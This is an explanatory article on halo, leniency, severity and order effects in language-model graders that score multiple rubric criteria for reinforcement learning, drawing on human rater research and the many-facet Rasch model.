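# Halo and order effects in AI graders that score several criteria for reinforcement learning

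## How a multi-criterion grader produces a reward

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running tests. No such program exists for a medical explanation or a legal memo, so developers increasingly use a second language model to score each answer against several written criteria.

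This second model is the grader, also called an LLM judge or a verifier. A criterion is one quality or requirement that gets its own verdict or score. The rubric is the full list of criteria, with their weights and any descriptions of the scale. The policy is the model being trained.

Employers and schools used forms like this long before AI developers did, and psychologists have documented the mistakes people make when filling them in. For example, raters let one strong impression influence every score on the form, or score more harshly than their colleagues. An AI grader fills in the same kind of form and may make similar mistakes, which then affect what the policy learns.

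### Where developers use rubric rewards

Researchers used rubrics to test models before rubrics became common in training. HealthBench, a widely used medical benchmark, contains 5,000 health conversations, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with points for what a good reply should contain and deductions for what it should avoid. A language model then uses the rubric to score each new reply.

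*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics of this kind for training. Language models wrote a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, working from a reference answer. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones, applying the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq, carry 5 points each. Four lesser ones carry 2 to 4 points, and one "pitfall" (a typical mistake) carries −1.

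A 7-billion-parameter model trained with such rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than the same model trained on a grader's overall 1-to-10 rating without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. The GPQA-Diamond gain is arguably more convincing because the test's questions have right answers. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so the policy may partly have learned what that grader scores highly.

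The older method for open-ended work is to have people pick the better of two answers and train a reward model to predict their choices. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a single preference label combines all the qualities of an answer, so developers lose control over any particular one. With a rubric, they can write down what they want and change it without collecting new comparisons. Wolfe lists creative writing and scientific reasoning among the important uses that automatic checks cannot evaluate.

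By 2026 the practice had spread well beyond medicine. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models with rubric rewards on medical, legal and financial tasks, and Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, did so on a small set of instruction-following tasks. Large developers have adopted it too. When DeepSeek trained its V4 series, it dropped conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks, prepared training data with rubrics and used the policy itself as the grader (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) calls rubrics the standard way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without ground truth.

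### From a prompt to an advantage

At each training step, the policy receives a batch of prompts and writes several responses to each. The responses to a single prompt form a prompt group. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, and Plesner and colleagues sampled 8.

The grader then judges each response on each criterion, often with a yes or no. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call a rubric with yes-or-no criteria atomic, and one that scores each quality separately, often on a scale, analytic. The difference matters little for the arithmetic. Rao and Callison-Burch's grading software, for example, assigns each step of a scale a fixed value between 0 and 1, so a middling score counts as a partial yes.

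Next comes a weighted sum. Let $v_j$ be the verdict on criterion $j$ (1 if the response meets it, 0 if it does not) and $w_j$ the weight of that criterion. Plesner and colleagues follow the HealthBench convention, in which the reward for a response is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

The score is the sum of the weights of all the criteria that the response meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Negative criteria describe faults, so meeting one subtracts points. A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative ones therefore gets exactly 1, and a response with serious faults can fall below 0.

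The reward alone does not yet tell the training algorithm what to do, since 0.6 might be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical training, solves this by comparing each response with the others in its prompt group. An earlier method, PPO, trained a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

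$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

When the grader scores only finished responses, every token (word or word fragment) in a response gets the same advantage. The update makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. An invented rubric for this prompt has three positive criteria, worth 10 points together, and one negative criterion. The policy writes four responses:

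| Response | Says to see a doctor now (+5) | Explains why (+3) | Uses plain language (+2) | Gives a drug dose without advising a doctor (−4) | Sum | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | 10 | 1.0 | +1.13 |
| B | yes | no | yes | no | 7 | 0.7 | +0.45 |
| C | no | yes | yes | no | 5 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| D | no | no | yes | yes | −2 | −0.2 | −1.59 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.44, so response A's advantage is (1.0 − 0.5) / 0.44, or about 1.13. Response C omits the most important advice, but its advantage is zero because its reward equals the group mean. In a group with a higher mean, the same response would have a negative advantage.

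Implementations differ in how they compute the advantage. The table divides by the number of responses when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by one less gives a standard deviation of 0.51 and reduces response A's advantage to 0.98. *OR Else* (2026) notes that this choice affects the estimate, and adds a small constant to the advantage's denominator to prevent division by zero.

Reward formulas can vary more in how they handle negative criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for avoiding each fault and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all weights. Response B would then earn (7 + 4) / 14, or 0.79, and response D 0.14. For any one prompt, this formula only stretches and shifts the scores from the first, and GRPO's subtraction and division cancel both changes, so the advantages in the table stay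 the same. Rao and Callison-Burch do change the advantages, because they set scores below 0 to 0. This raises response D from −0.2 to 0 and the group mean to 0.55, which puts response C below average, with an advantage of −0.14.

The weight of a negative criterion can also have the wrong sign for its wording. One science rubric from Gunjal and colleagues gives a weight of −1 to a pitfall which says that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" a certain point about solubility. If the grader reads this literally, an answer that avoids the mistake meets the criterion and loses a point. In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues phrased pitfalls positively and gave them a weight of 0.9, against 1.0 for essential criteria. *G3PO* (2026), which reuses the medical rubrics for evaluation, makes each pitfall's weight positive but keeps its wording, to avoid reversing the meaning by rewriting it.

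Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in reward into a large advantage. If four responses to a prompt with a longer rubric score 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72, the last one gets an advantage of 1.73, more than response A got for being far better than the others in its group. The formula magnifies a grading error as much as a real difference in quality. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises GRPO for the uneven weighting of prompts that this division causes. If all the rewards in a group are identical, the group contributes no update, as *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) explains.

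### Isolated grading, joint grading and learned reward models

The formulas don't specify how the grader reaches its verdicts. In isolated grading, each call gives the grader the prompt, the response and one criterion, and the grader returns one verdict. Ordinary code then weights the verdicts and adds them up. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. Rao and Callison-Burch make it the default in their software, and *G3PO* uses it with Claude Opus 5 as the grader.

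In joint grading, one call covers the whole rubric. The grader may return a separate verdict for each criterion, which code can combine as before, or only an overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues tested the second version, which they call implicit aggregation. They listed all the criteria in the prompt and asked for a single number from 1 to 10, which left the trade-offs between criteria to the model. This produced their best policies overall, and they describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but potentially brittle. However, a single overall rating leaves no criterion scores to inspect. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes the same arrangement as a baseline for grading long research reports.

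Many systems fall between grading one criterion per call and grading all of them in a single call, mostly because of cost. Plesner and colleagues used one criterion per call for the expensive models that evaluated their finished policies, but up to three per call for the graders that supplied training rewards. On their HealthBench sample, one criterion per call meant 11.6 calls per response, and up to three meant 4.3. Each of their training steps involved 960 responses, so at those rates a step would need about 11,000 calls with one criterion per call and about 4,100 with up to three.

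A third arrangement replaces the written rubric with a learned reward model that has one output per attribute. Given a prompt and a response, the model directly produces a score for each attribute, such as helpfulness, correctness and clarity. It is trained on examples that people have rated on each attribute, and a weighted sum can turn its outputs into a reward as before. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats such multi-objective reward models as a relative of rubric methods. They run quickly, but their attributes are fixed, whereas a rubric can change from prompt to prompt. A developer who wants a new criterion needs new ratings and more training. Using preference data for each criterion takes even more work because, as Wolfe notes, it requires a separate reward model for every criterion.

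### Four kinds of rating error

The errors that psychologists found in human raters are easiest to see in a staff appraisal. For example, a manager might spend an afternoon scoring a dozen employees from 1 to 5 on punctuality, teamwork and report writing.

Halo is the correlation among the scores that one rater gives on different criteria. Some of it is true halo, because good qualities often go together. A conscientious employee, for example, may be both punctual and a careful writer. The rest is halo error, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. It occurs when a manager who admires an employee's reports also gives that employee a higher score for punctuality without checking the attendance record. Isolated grading, which scores each criterion in a separate call, does not rule out halo error in an AI grader, because every call still includes the whole response.

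Severity is a rater's systematic tendency to score lower than a reference standard, and leniency is the tendency to score higher. For example, a severe manager consistently gives employees a 3 when a panel of experienced colleagues would agree on a 4. Graders in any of the three arrangements can be severe or lenient.

A criterion-order effect is a change in a criterion's score caused by its place in the rubric. A manager might give an employee a 4 for teamwork when it comes first on the form, but a 3 when it follows a poor mark for punctuality. In AI grading, this effect can occur only when a call contains more than one criterion, so grading each criterion in a separate call avoids it.

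A carry-over effect is a change in a response's score caused by earlier responses or scores that the rater has seen. Contrast moves the score away from the earlier ones, so a manager may underrate an average employee right after reviewing an excellent one. Assimilation moves the score towards the earlier ones, as when a manager who has just given five 4s in a row gives a sixth. A grader that starts afresh for each response has nothing to carry over unless its prompt includes other responses or scores. Rao and Callison-Burch's software can add scored examples to the prompt, and *Tournament-GRPO* places competing responses side by side.

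## What research on human raters found about halo and leniency

In 1915 Edward Thorndike studied supervisors' ratings of employees at two large industrial companies and found that scores for different traits, such as intelligence, diligence and technical skill, correlated strongly. He found the same pattern when US Army officers rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. For three of these officers, ratings of physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character.

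In a 1920 paper, Thorndike called such correlations too high and too even. He did not believe that a man's build reveals that much about his mind or character. If the officers had judged each quality separately, closely related qualities should also have correlated much more strongly than unrelated ones. He concluded that raters tend to see a person as generally good or generally inferior, and that this feeling influences every score.

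### True halo and halo error

Thorndike's argument depends on an assumption about how strongly physique and intelligence actually correlate. Most readers will accept that assumption for a trait like physique. The true correlation is harder to judge for teamwork and punctuality, or for the accuracy and completeness of a medical answer.

A high correlation between scores on different criteria does not by itself prove that halo error inflated it. The psychologist William Cooper, who called halo error "illusory halo", made this problem explicit in a 1981 review. *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing* (Kim, 2020) quotes his definition of halo as "putatively inflated correlations", where "putatively" allows that the correlations may not be inflated. Suppose a manager's scores for punctuality and teamwork correlate at 0.60. If careful independent measurement gives a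 correlation of 0.40, the excess of 0.20 is halo error, but if it also gives 0.60, there is no excess.

Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and consequences of halo error*, concluded that in most workplaces nobody can separate the true part of halo from the illusory part. Employers rarely have the independent measurement needed to do so.

An experiment can show halo error more directly by changing the rater's overall impression while keeping the specific qualities the same. In a 1977 experiment, students watched an instructor behave either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version found the instructor's personal attributes more irritating, although they had enough information to judge each attribute separately. They also said that these attributes had made them dislike the instructor, when in fact their dislike had made the attributes seem irritating. A rater's sincere explanation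 of a score is therefore weak evidence that the score is free of halo error.

*Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) separates this strong form of halo from a weaker one, in which a general impression only fills gaps where the rater lacks clear information. The weaker form is easier to defend, since a manager who has never seen an employee's reports has to guess from something, but the resulting score still looks like an observation when it is a guess.

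### Three accounts of how halo error arises

In 1990 Sebastiano Fisicaro and Charles Lance set out three accounts of how halo arises, which Eckes and Jin (2022) summarise in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*. Under the general-impression account, the rater's overall view of the work affects every score. Kim suggests that asking for an overall mark alongside the detailed ones on a form encourages this.

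Under the salient-dimension account, one striking quality affects the scores for the other criteria. Eckes and Jin give legible handwriting and a strong voice as examples. A criterion can also stand out because it is heavily weighted, as in Kim's example of an essay form that gives 30 of its 100 points to content and only 5 to mechanics.

Under the inadequate-discrimination account, halo occurs when a rater does not distinguish between the criteria, perhaps because their descriptions are vague. For example, a rater who is unsure how "vocabulary" differs from "language use" may reward the same sophisticated wording under both.

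An invented essay shows how the scores might differ, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rater | Content | Organisation | Vocabulary | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halo error | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| General impression: "a good essay" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Salient dimension: impressed by the content | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Inadequate discrimination: merges vocabulary and grammar | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A rater's general impression of an essay pulls all its scores towards the middle of their range. If the essay has strong content and weak grammar, for example, the content score loses a point and the grammar score gains one. A salient criterion keeps its own score and pulls the other scores towards it. Poor discrimination between criteria affects only the scores for the criteria that the rater confuses.

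A single essay can't show which process is at work, but each process should produce a different pattern of correlations across many essays. A general impression raises the correlations between all the criteria, and the excess disappears among essays that made the same overall impression. If content is the salient dimension, the excess disappears among essays with the same content score. Poor discrimination raises the correlation between vocabulary and grammar, and this excess remains even among essays that made the same overall impression. The first two patterns can look similar in practice, because a quality that stands out to the rater usually shapes the overall impression too.

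Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994) tested the three accounts and found that the general-impression account best fitted the observed halo error. In *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994) then tried to create conditions that would favour each account in turn. General-impression halo appeared even in the conditions designed to produce the other kinds. They concluded that halo error is a single phenomenon and proposed defining it as the influence of a general impression on specific ratings. This is good evidence about people. The other two accounts are still useful to someone who writes rubrics, since clearer wording can help a grader tell two criteria apart but may do little about an overall impression.

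Halo error also does not seem to be a fixed trait of the rater. *Is halo error a property of the rater* examined how well the size of a rater's halo error in one situation predicted its size in another. In the laboratory part, average stability coefficients were only about 0.20 when the behaviour being rated changed and 0.18 when the people changed too. Stability was moderate when raters judged the same people in the same episodes, but very low again in ratings of real teachers. So halo error measured on one set of work may be a poor predictor of the same rater's halo error on the next.

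### How much of a rating comes from the rater

Studies of job ratings give some idea of how large these errors are. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined 90 years of research on correlations among rated aspects of job performance. They wanted to know whether the correlations come from a general factor, meaning that some people do better in all aspects of the job, or from the raters.

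One study of job performance ratings found that halo inflated the correlations between aspects of performance by 33% when supervisors gave the ratings and by 63% when colleagues did. A true correlation of 0.45, for example, would rise to about 0.60 for supervisors and 0.73 for colleagues. But after the researchers controlled for halo and three other sources of measurement error, a general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance in performance. Treating all correlation among criteria as error would therefore discard a good deal of real information.

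Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, divided the variance in ratings by source, using two data sets of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates scored each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also scored themselves. The individual rater's habits accounted for 62% of the variance in one data set and 53% in the other. The managers' performance, general and specific together, accounted for only 21% and 25%.

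These "idiosyncratic rater effects" include anything that makes one rater's scores rise or fall together without a matching change in other raters' scores, so they reflect leniency as well as halo error.

Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2020), in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, point out that the statistical method behind these figures can give misleading results. In two samples, they separated the effect of the individual rater from the effect of the rater's role, such as boss or subordinate. When they averaged the scores from the questions on each aspect of performance, individual rater effects fell to about 17% of the variance in one sample and 6% in the other. The rater's role had a much larger effect. A boss and a subordinate see different sides of a manager, so their disagreement may be informative.

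In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, a later analysis of the supervisor ratings from the same data, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues attributed more than 49% of the variance to raters, a much higher figure again. The share clearly depends on who does the rating and which influences the analysis can separate, so it would be unwise to apply any one of these percentages to AI graders. The contribution of the individual criteria is more consistently small, which means the scores under the forms' many headings mostly repeated a general verdict. In the 2020 analysis, a person's particular strengths and weaknesses accounted for less than 3% of the variance once the researchers had averaged the questions, and among supervisors for between 1% and 11%.

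Some of the disagreement between supervisors may also be legitimate, because they watch an employee in different settings. The usual estimate of the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same person is about 0.52. The later analysis cites a provisional figure of around 0.8 for occupations where two raters observe the same person at the same time. AI graders are closer to the second case, because two graders that receive the same response have the same evidence. Differences in what they observed therefore cannot explain a disagreement between them.

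### Competing definitions of halo and leniency

Researchers who agreed that halo and leniency were errors still measured them in different ways. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from the late 1970s and found four measures of halo:

- the correlations between criteria
- the number of underlying factors that a statistical analysis finds in those correlations, with fewer factors meaning more halo
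- the spread of one rater's scores for one person across the criteria, with a narrow spread meaning more halo
- the extent to which particular raters favour particular people across all the criteria.

They also found three measures of leniency. The most common compared the average score with the midpoint of the scale. Another tested whether average scores differed between raters, and the third tested whether scores were bunched at the high end.

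The choice of halo measure can change a study's conclusion. Saal and colleagues had police sergeants rate their subordinates on two kinds of form to see which produced better ratings. One form did better on the correlations between criteria, the other did better on the spread of scores, and factor analysis showed no difference. The measures of leniency also gave conflicting results.

Suppose half the raters on a panel are harsh and half are generous. Their average may sit exactly at the midpoint of the scale, which suggests no leniency, even though a comparison between raters shows large differences in severity. If all the raters are equally generous, comparing them does not reveal their leniency.

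Another reason not to judge leniency against the scale's midpoint is that employers select and train people so that average performance will be above it, as Saal and colleagues note. Reinforcement learning is likewise meant to improve a policy's answers. If they improve, an accurate grader should give higher scores, so a rising average does not show that the grader has become lenient. Establishing leniency requires comparing the scores with a reference standard for the same work.

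### Why less halo can mean worse ratings

Researchers can measure rater accuracy directly if they have a reference standard. Borman (1977), in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, created one by having fourteen experts rate taped performances in two jobs on several aspects. The experts agreed very closely, and Borman used their average ratings as true scores. He then compared these with the ratings of 146 students who had watched the same tapes.

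Lee Cronbach had shown in 1955 that a single figure for accuracy hides several different kinds of mistake. Let $d_{ij}$ be the rater's score for person $i$ on criterion $j$ minus the true score. With $n$ people and $k$ criteria, the average squared error has four parts:

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^2 = \bar d^{\,2} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\bar d_{i\cdot}-\bar d)^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_j(\bar d_{\cdot j}-\bar d)^2 + \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}(d_{ij}-\bar d_{i\cdot}-\bar d_{\cdot j}+\bar d)^2$$

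Here $\bar d$ is the rater's average error, $\bar d_{i\cdot}$ the average error for one person and $\bar d_{\cdot j}$ the average error on one criterion. In order, the four parts are:

- **Elevation:** the rater scores everyone too high or too low overall.
- **Differential elevation:** the rater gets the overall differences between people wrong.
- **Stereotype accuracy:** the rater gets the average differences between criteria wrong, for example by being too strict about punctuality for everyone.
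- **Differential accuracy:** the rater misses the particular strengths and weaknesses of each person.

Despite the names of the last two, a larger value means a less accurate rater.

In the invented example below, a trusted panel and four raters score three employees. Each rater makes only one kind of mistake. Each cell gives the scores for punctuality, teamwork and report writing, in that order, and the last column shows the average correlation between criteria, the simplest measure of halo.

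| Rater | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Elevation | Differential elevation | Stereotype accuracy | Differential accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted panel | 5, 4, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | – | – | – | – | 0.46 |
| Severe on everything | 4, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Underrates Ana, overrates Ben | 4, 3, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
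| Strict on punctuality, generous on reports | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Gives each person one score throughout | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The rater in the bottom row has as much halo as possible but the smallest total error of the four. The rater who puts Ben ahead of Ana has the same average correlation as the panel, so this measure of halo does not detect the mistake. Of these two raters, only the one with halo ranks the employees correctly if the employer adds the three scores with equal weights.

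The halo rater does cause trouble when the criteria have very different weights. If report writing counts five times as much as each of the others, Ben beats Ana by 25 to 24 on the panel's scores, but Ana beats Ben by 28 to 21 on the halo rater's. Halo error also makes the scores poor feedback, because Ana wouldn't learn from them that her reports are weaker than her punctuality. Kim makes a similar point about language learners, who often acquire different writing skills at different speeds.

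Real ratings show a similarly weak connection between these measures and accuracy. Murphy and Balzer (1989), in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, combined ten studies with 1,096 participants. They compared measures of halo, leniency and range restriction (using only a narrow part of the scale) with Cronbach's four measures of accuracy. The average correlation was 0.05, too weak for the error measures to be good substitutes for accuracy. Murphy and Balzer found no conditions under which the relationship changed, and the data did not support the idea that error measures are at least sometimes valid indicators of accuracy.

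Random mistakes are part of the explanation, because they lower the correlations between criteria. A rater who assigned scores at random would produce correlations near zero and appear free of halo, although the scores would be worthless. Random mistakes can also hide real halo error. Suppose two criteria have a true correlation of 0.60, and a rater's general impression raises the correlation between their scores to 0.75. If 60% of the variance in each score is consistent and the rest is noise, the observed correlation falls to 0.75 × 0.60, or 0.45. An analyst who knew the true correlation would conclude that the rater had too little halo.

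A general impression can also be right. A rater who has a sound view of an employee's overall ability but only a hazy memory of their teamwork may rate the teamwork more accurately by relying on the general impression. Cooper called the surprising link between halo and accuracy the halo-accuracy paradox. Kim reports that Murphy, Jako and Anhalt accept that halo can make ratings more reliable when the ratings are used to rank people on overall performance.

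Observed halo, the correlation between ratings of different qualities, may not reliably follow true halo, the real correlation between those qualities. Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, showed people sets of videotapes in which the real correlations varied widely. Only extreme differences in those correlations produced reliable differences in the ratings. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found no relationship between the amount of true halo and the amount of halo error. A developer therefore cannot assume that criteria that are truly correlated will produce more halo error, or less, than criteria that are not.

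Murphy, Jako and Anhalt concluded from this kind of evidence that applied researchers should stop using halo indices as outcome measures, because the indices mix true and illusory halo and because the harm from halo error is often unclear. Their objection is strongest against a team that has only the grader's own scores and tries to lower the correlations between criteria. It is much weaker when the team also has trusted scores for the same work, because the team can then check whether a change made the grader more accurate.

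Eckes and Jin dispute the 1993 conclusion that true and illusory halo are impossible to separate in most real settings. They used a newer statistical model designed to detect raters who treat all the criteria as equally difficult when other raters do not. In one set of German writing tests, it flagged three of 12 raters for possible illusory halo. However, the model fitted the data no better than a standard one without halo, so these results are tentative and need follow-up.

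### Why people are lenient

A manager may also give a score they know is wrong. An employee who deserves a 2 may get a 3 because the manager would have to defend the 2 in an awkward meeting and then keep working with that person. Pay and promotion can add to the pressure. Jackson and colleagues describe a family of theories, called mediated models, in which the rater's goals and office politics influence the recorded score.

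An AI grader need not have this motive, because it does not have to face the policy after a low score or protect a working relationship with it. Measures that make it easier for managers to be honest, such as keeping their ratings confidential, may therefore have no effect on an AI grader. It can still be lenient for other reasons. A vague scale description may leave room for generous scores, and training that rewards a model for pleasing users may make it less likely to criticise.

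## Measuring a grader's severity, correcting it and detecting drift

To find out how severe a grader is, a developer needs an anchor set, which is a fixed set of responses with trusted scores. The check has five steps:

1. Collect responses that cover the full range of quality, and have at least two qualified people score each one on every criterion.
2. Grade them with the exact prompt, model version and settings that will produce the reward.
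3. Subtract the average trusted score from the grader's average, for each criterion and for the total. A negative result means the grader is severe, and a positive one means it is lenient.
4. With several graders or many criteria, fit a many-facet Rasch model, which separates the grader's severity from the difficulty of the criterion and the quality of the response.
5. Repeat the subtraction separately for weak, middling and strong responses, since one average can hide errors in opposite directions.

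### Why correlation misses severity

A common shortcut is to report only how well the grader's scores correlate with human ones. A correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It compares each score with the average of its own set, so adding a constant $c$ to every score changes nothing:

$$\operatorname{corr}(x + c,\; y) = \operatorname{corr}(x,\; y)$$

Suppose people give four essays 400, 500, 600 and 700 points, and a grader gives them 200, 300, 400 and 500. The correlation is 1, but with a pass mark of 450, people would pass three essays and the grader only one.

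Exact-agreement statistics, by contrast, fall when a grader is severe but don't show that severity is the reason. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) simulated a panel of people and AI graders whose agreement was worse than chance. Agreement rose substantially once they removed each grader's average tendency, so most of the apparent conflict was a difference in severity.

### The many-facet Rasch model

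Comparing averages is fair only if every grader scores the same responses. If one grader happens to get the weaker half, its low average may reflect the work. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989, handles this by estimating quality, difficulty and severity together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version equivalent to

$$\ln \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - (\alpha_j + \delta_i + \tau_k)$$

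Here $P(k)$ is the probability that grader $j$ gives response $n$ a score of $k$ on criterion $i$. The left side is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds of that score against the next one down. Four terms determine it:

- $\theta_n$ is the quality of the response. Better responses have better odds of the higher score.
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the criterion. High scores are harder to get on some criteria than on others, whoever does the grading.
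- $\alpha_j$ is the severity of the grader.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold for score $k$. The step from 4 to 5, for example, may be harder than the step from 2 to 3.

A yes-or-no criterion has only one step, so its threshold can be set to zero. If a response's quality exceeds the criterion's difficulty by 1, a grader with zero severity says yes 73% of the time and one with a severity of 1 does so 50% of the time. If quality exceeds difficulty by 4, the figures are 98% and 95%. The same severity therefore lowers the chance of a yes much more for a middling response than for an excellent one. The model predicts an offset that shrinks towards the ends of the scale, but a single severity value cannot explain an offset that changes sign.

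The model gives only relative values, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the quality and difficulty terms at values from human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine AI graders that had rated social media comments on a ten-question hate speech scale. All nine were less severe than the median human rater. A high score on this scale meant a more hateful comment, so these "less severe" graders were quicker to rate a comment as hateful, which most people would call strict.

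Negative criteria in a rubric create the same problem. A grader that readily marks "gives a drug dose without advising a doctor" as met looks lenient in the model, but its verdicts lower the reward. Reversing the verdicts on negative criteria before fitting the model avoids this, because a higher score then always means a better response.

A grader's severity can also differ by criterion, so a single correction per grader would leave criterion-specific errors in place. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each pairing of grader and question, 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. The graders were generally less likely than expected to call a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal, and more likely to give it the overall label of hate speech.

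The thresholds should also rise with the score. If they don't, the grader is not using the steps of the scale as intended. On the question about violence, the graders agreed closely with one another, but their thresholds were out of order. Merging neighbouring scores may fix this.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the standard model is limited because it assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that their severity does not depend on the order in which they rate.

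### Twelve graders on the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most thorough study of severity in AI graders so far. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting any data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. The rubric has five criteria worth 200 points each. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays from a public research collection. Each model scored each essay three times, and the API calls cost about $460.

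On the Portuguese essays, the graders' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, a spread of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. That is 44 points per criterion, more than a full 40-point step of the rubric. Yet all twelve correlations with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Five of the graders show how little the two measures have to do with each other:

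| Grader | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Typical error | Typical error without the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 180 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error in points. The last column can be calculated from the others, because the squared typical error equals the squared average difference plus the square of the remaining error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest of the twelve graders but would have the smallest error if a developer could remove its offset completely. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient grader, would have the largest error.

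Two trained people scored each English essay, and their averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the eleven AI graders' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. This comparison is a little unfair because eleven graders are more likely than two to include an extreme one, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The AI graders' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the people's.

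The human reference for the Portuguese essays is weak. The scores come from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave them. This doesn't affect the 219-point spread, which compares the graders with one another, but it makes the position of zero uncertain. The English scores are better evidence that these graders are harsh. All eleven graders, including Llama 3.3 70B, scored lower than the two trained raters on all four sets of essays. Llama 3.3 70B's scores were lower by an average of 19% of the range.

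Severity also depended on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics, the order of the graders from harshest to most lenient changed considerably for the English rubrics but barely for the Portuguese one. Asking for one overall score instead of five criterion scores shifted some graders' severity by up to 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores.

Two of the planned tests did not confirm their hypotheses. The first tested whether correcting for severity would change which graders agree best with people. Sixteen pairs of graders swapped places, but even the largest swap was well within what chance could produce. The test could have missed small effects. The second tested whether averaging three calls would make a grader as accurate as a second trained person, and the best grader reached that accuracy on only one of the four English sets. Averaging one grader's calls reduces the random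 variation between them, which was 7.8% of the total variance in the Portuguese scores, but does not affect differences in severity, which were 16.7%.

The Rasch model fitted these data poorly because the five scores from a single call were more alike than the model allows. Sunkavalli therefore relied mainly on raw points. When every grader has scored every essay, as here, simple averages rank the graders in the same order as the model does.

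### Harsh on essays, lenient on agents

Graders of agents' work tend to err in the other direction. The agents here are models that carry out computer tasks, such as editing a file or using a website, in up to 100 steps. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,019 recorded runs as successes or failures, then had 27 models do the same using the agent's written record and the last five screenshots.

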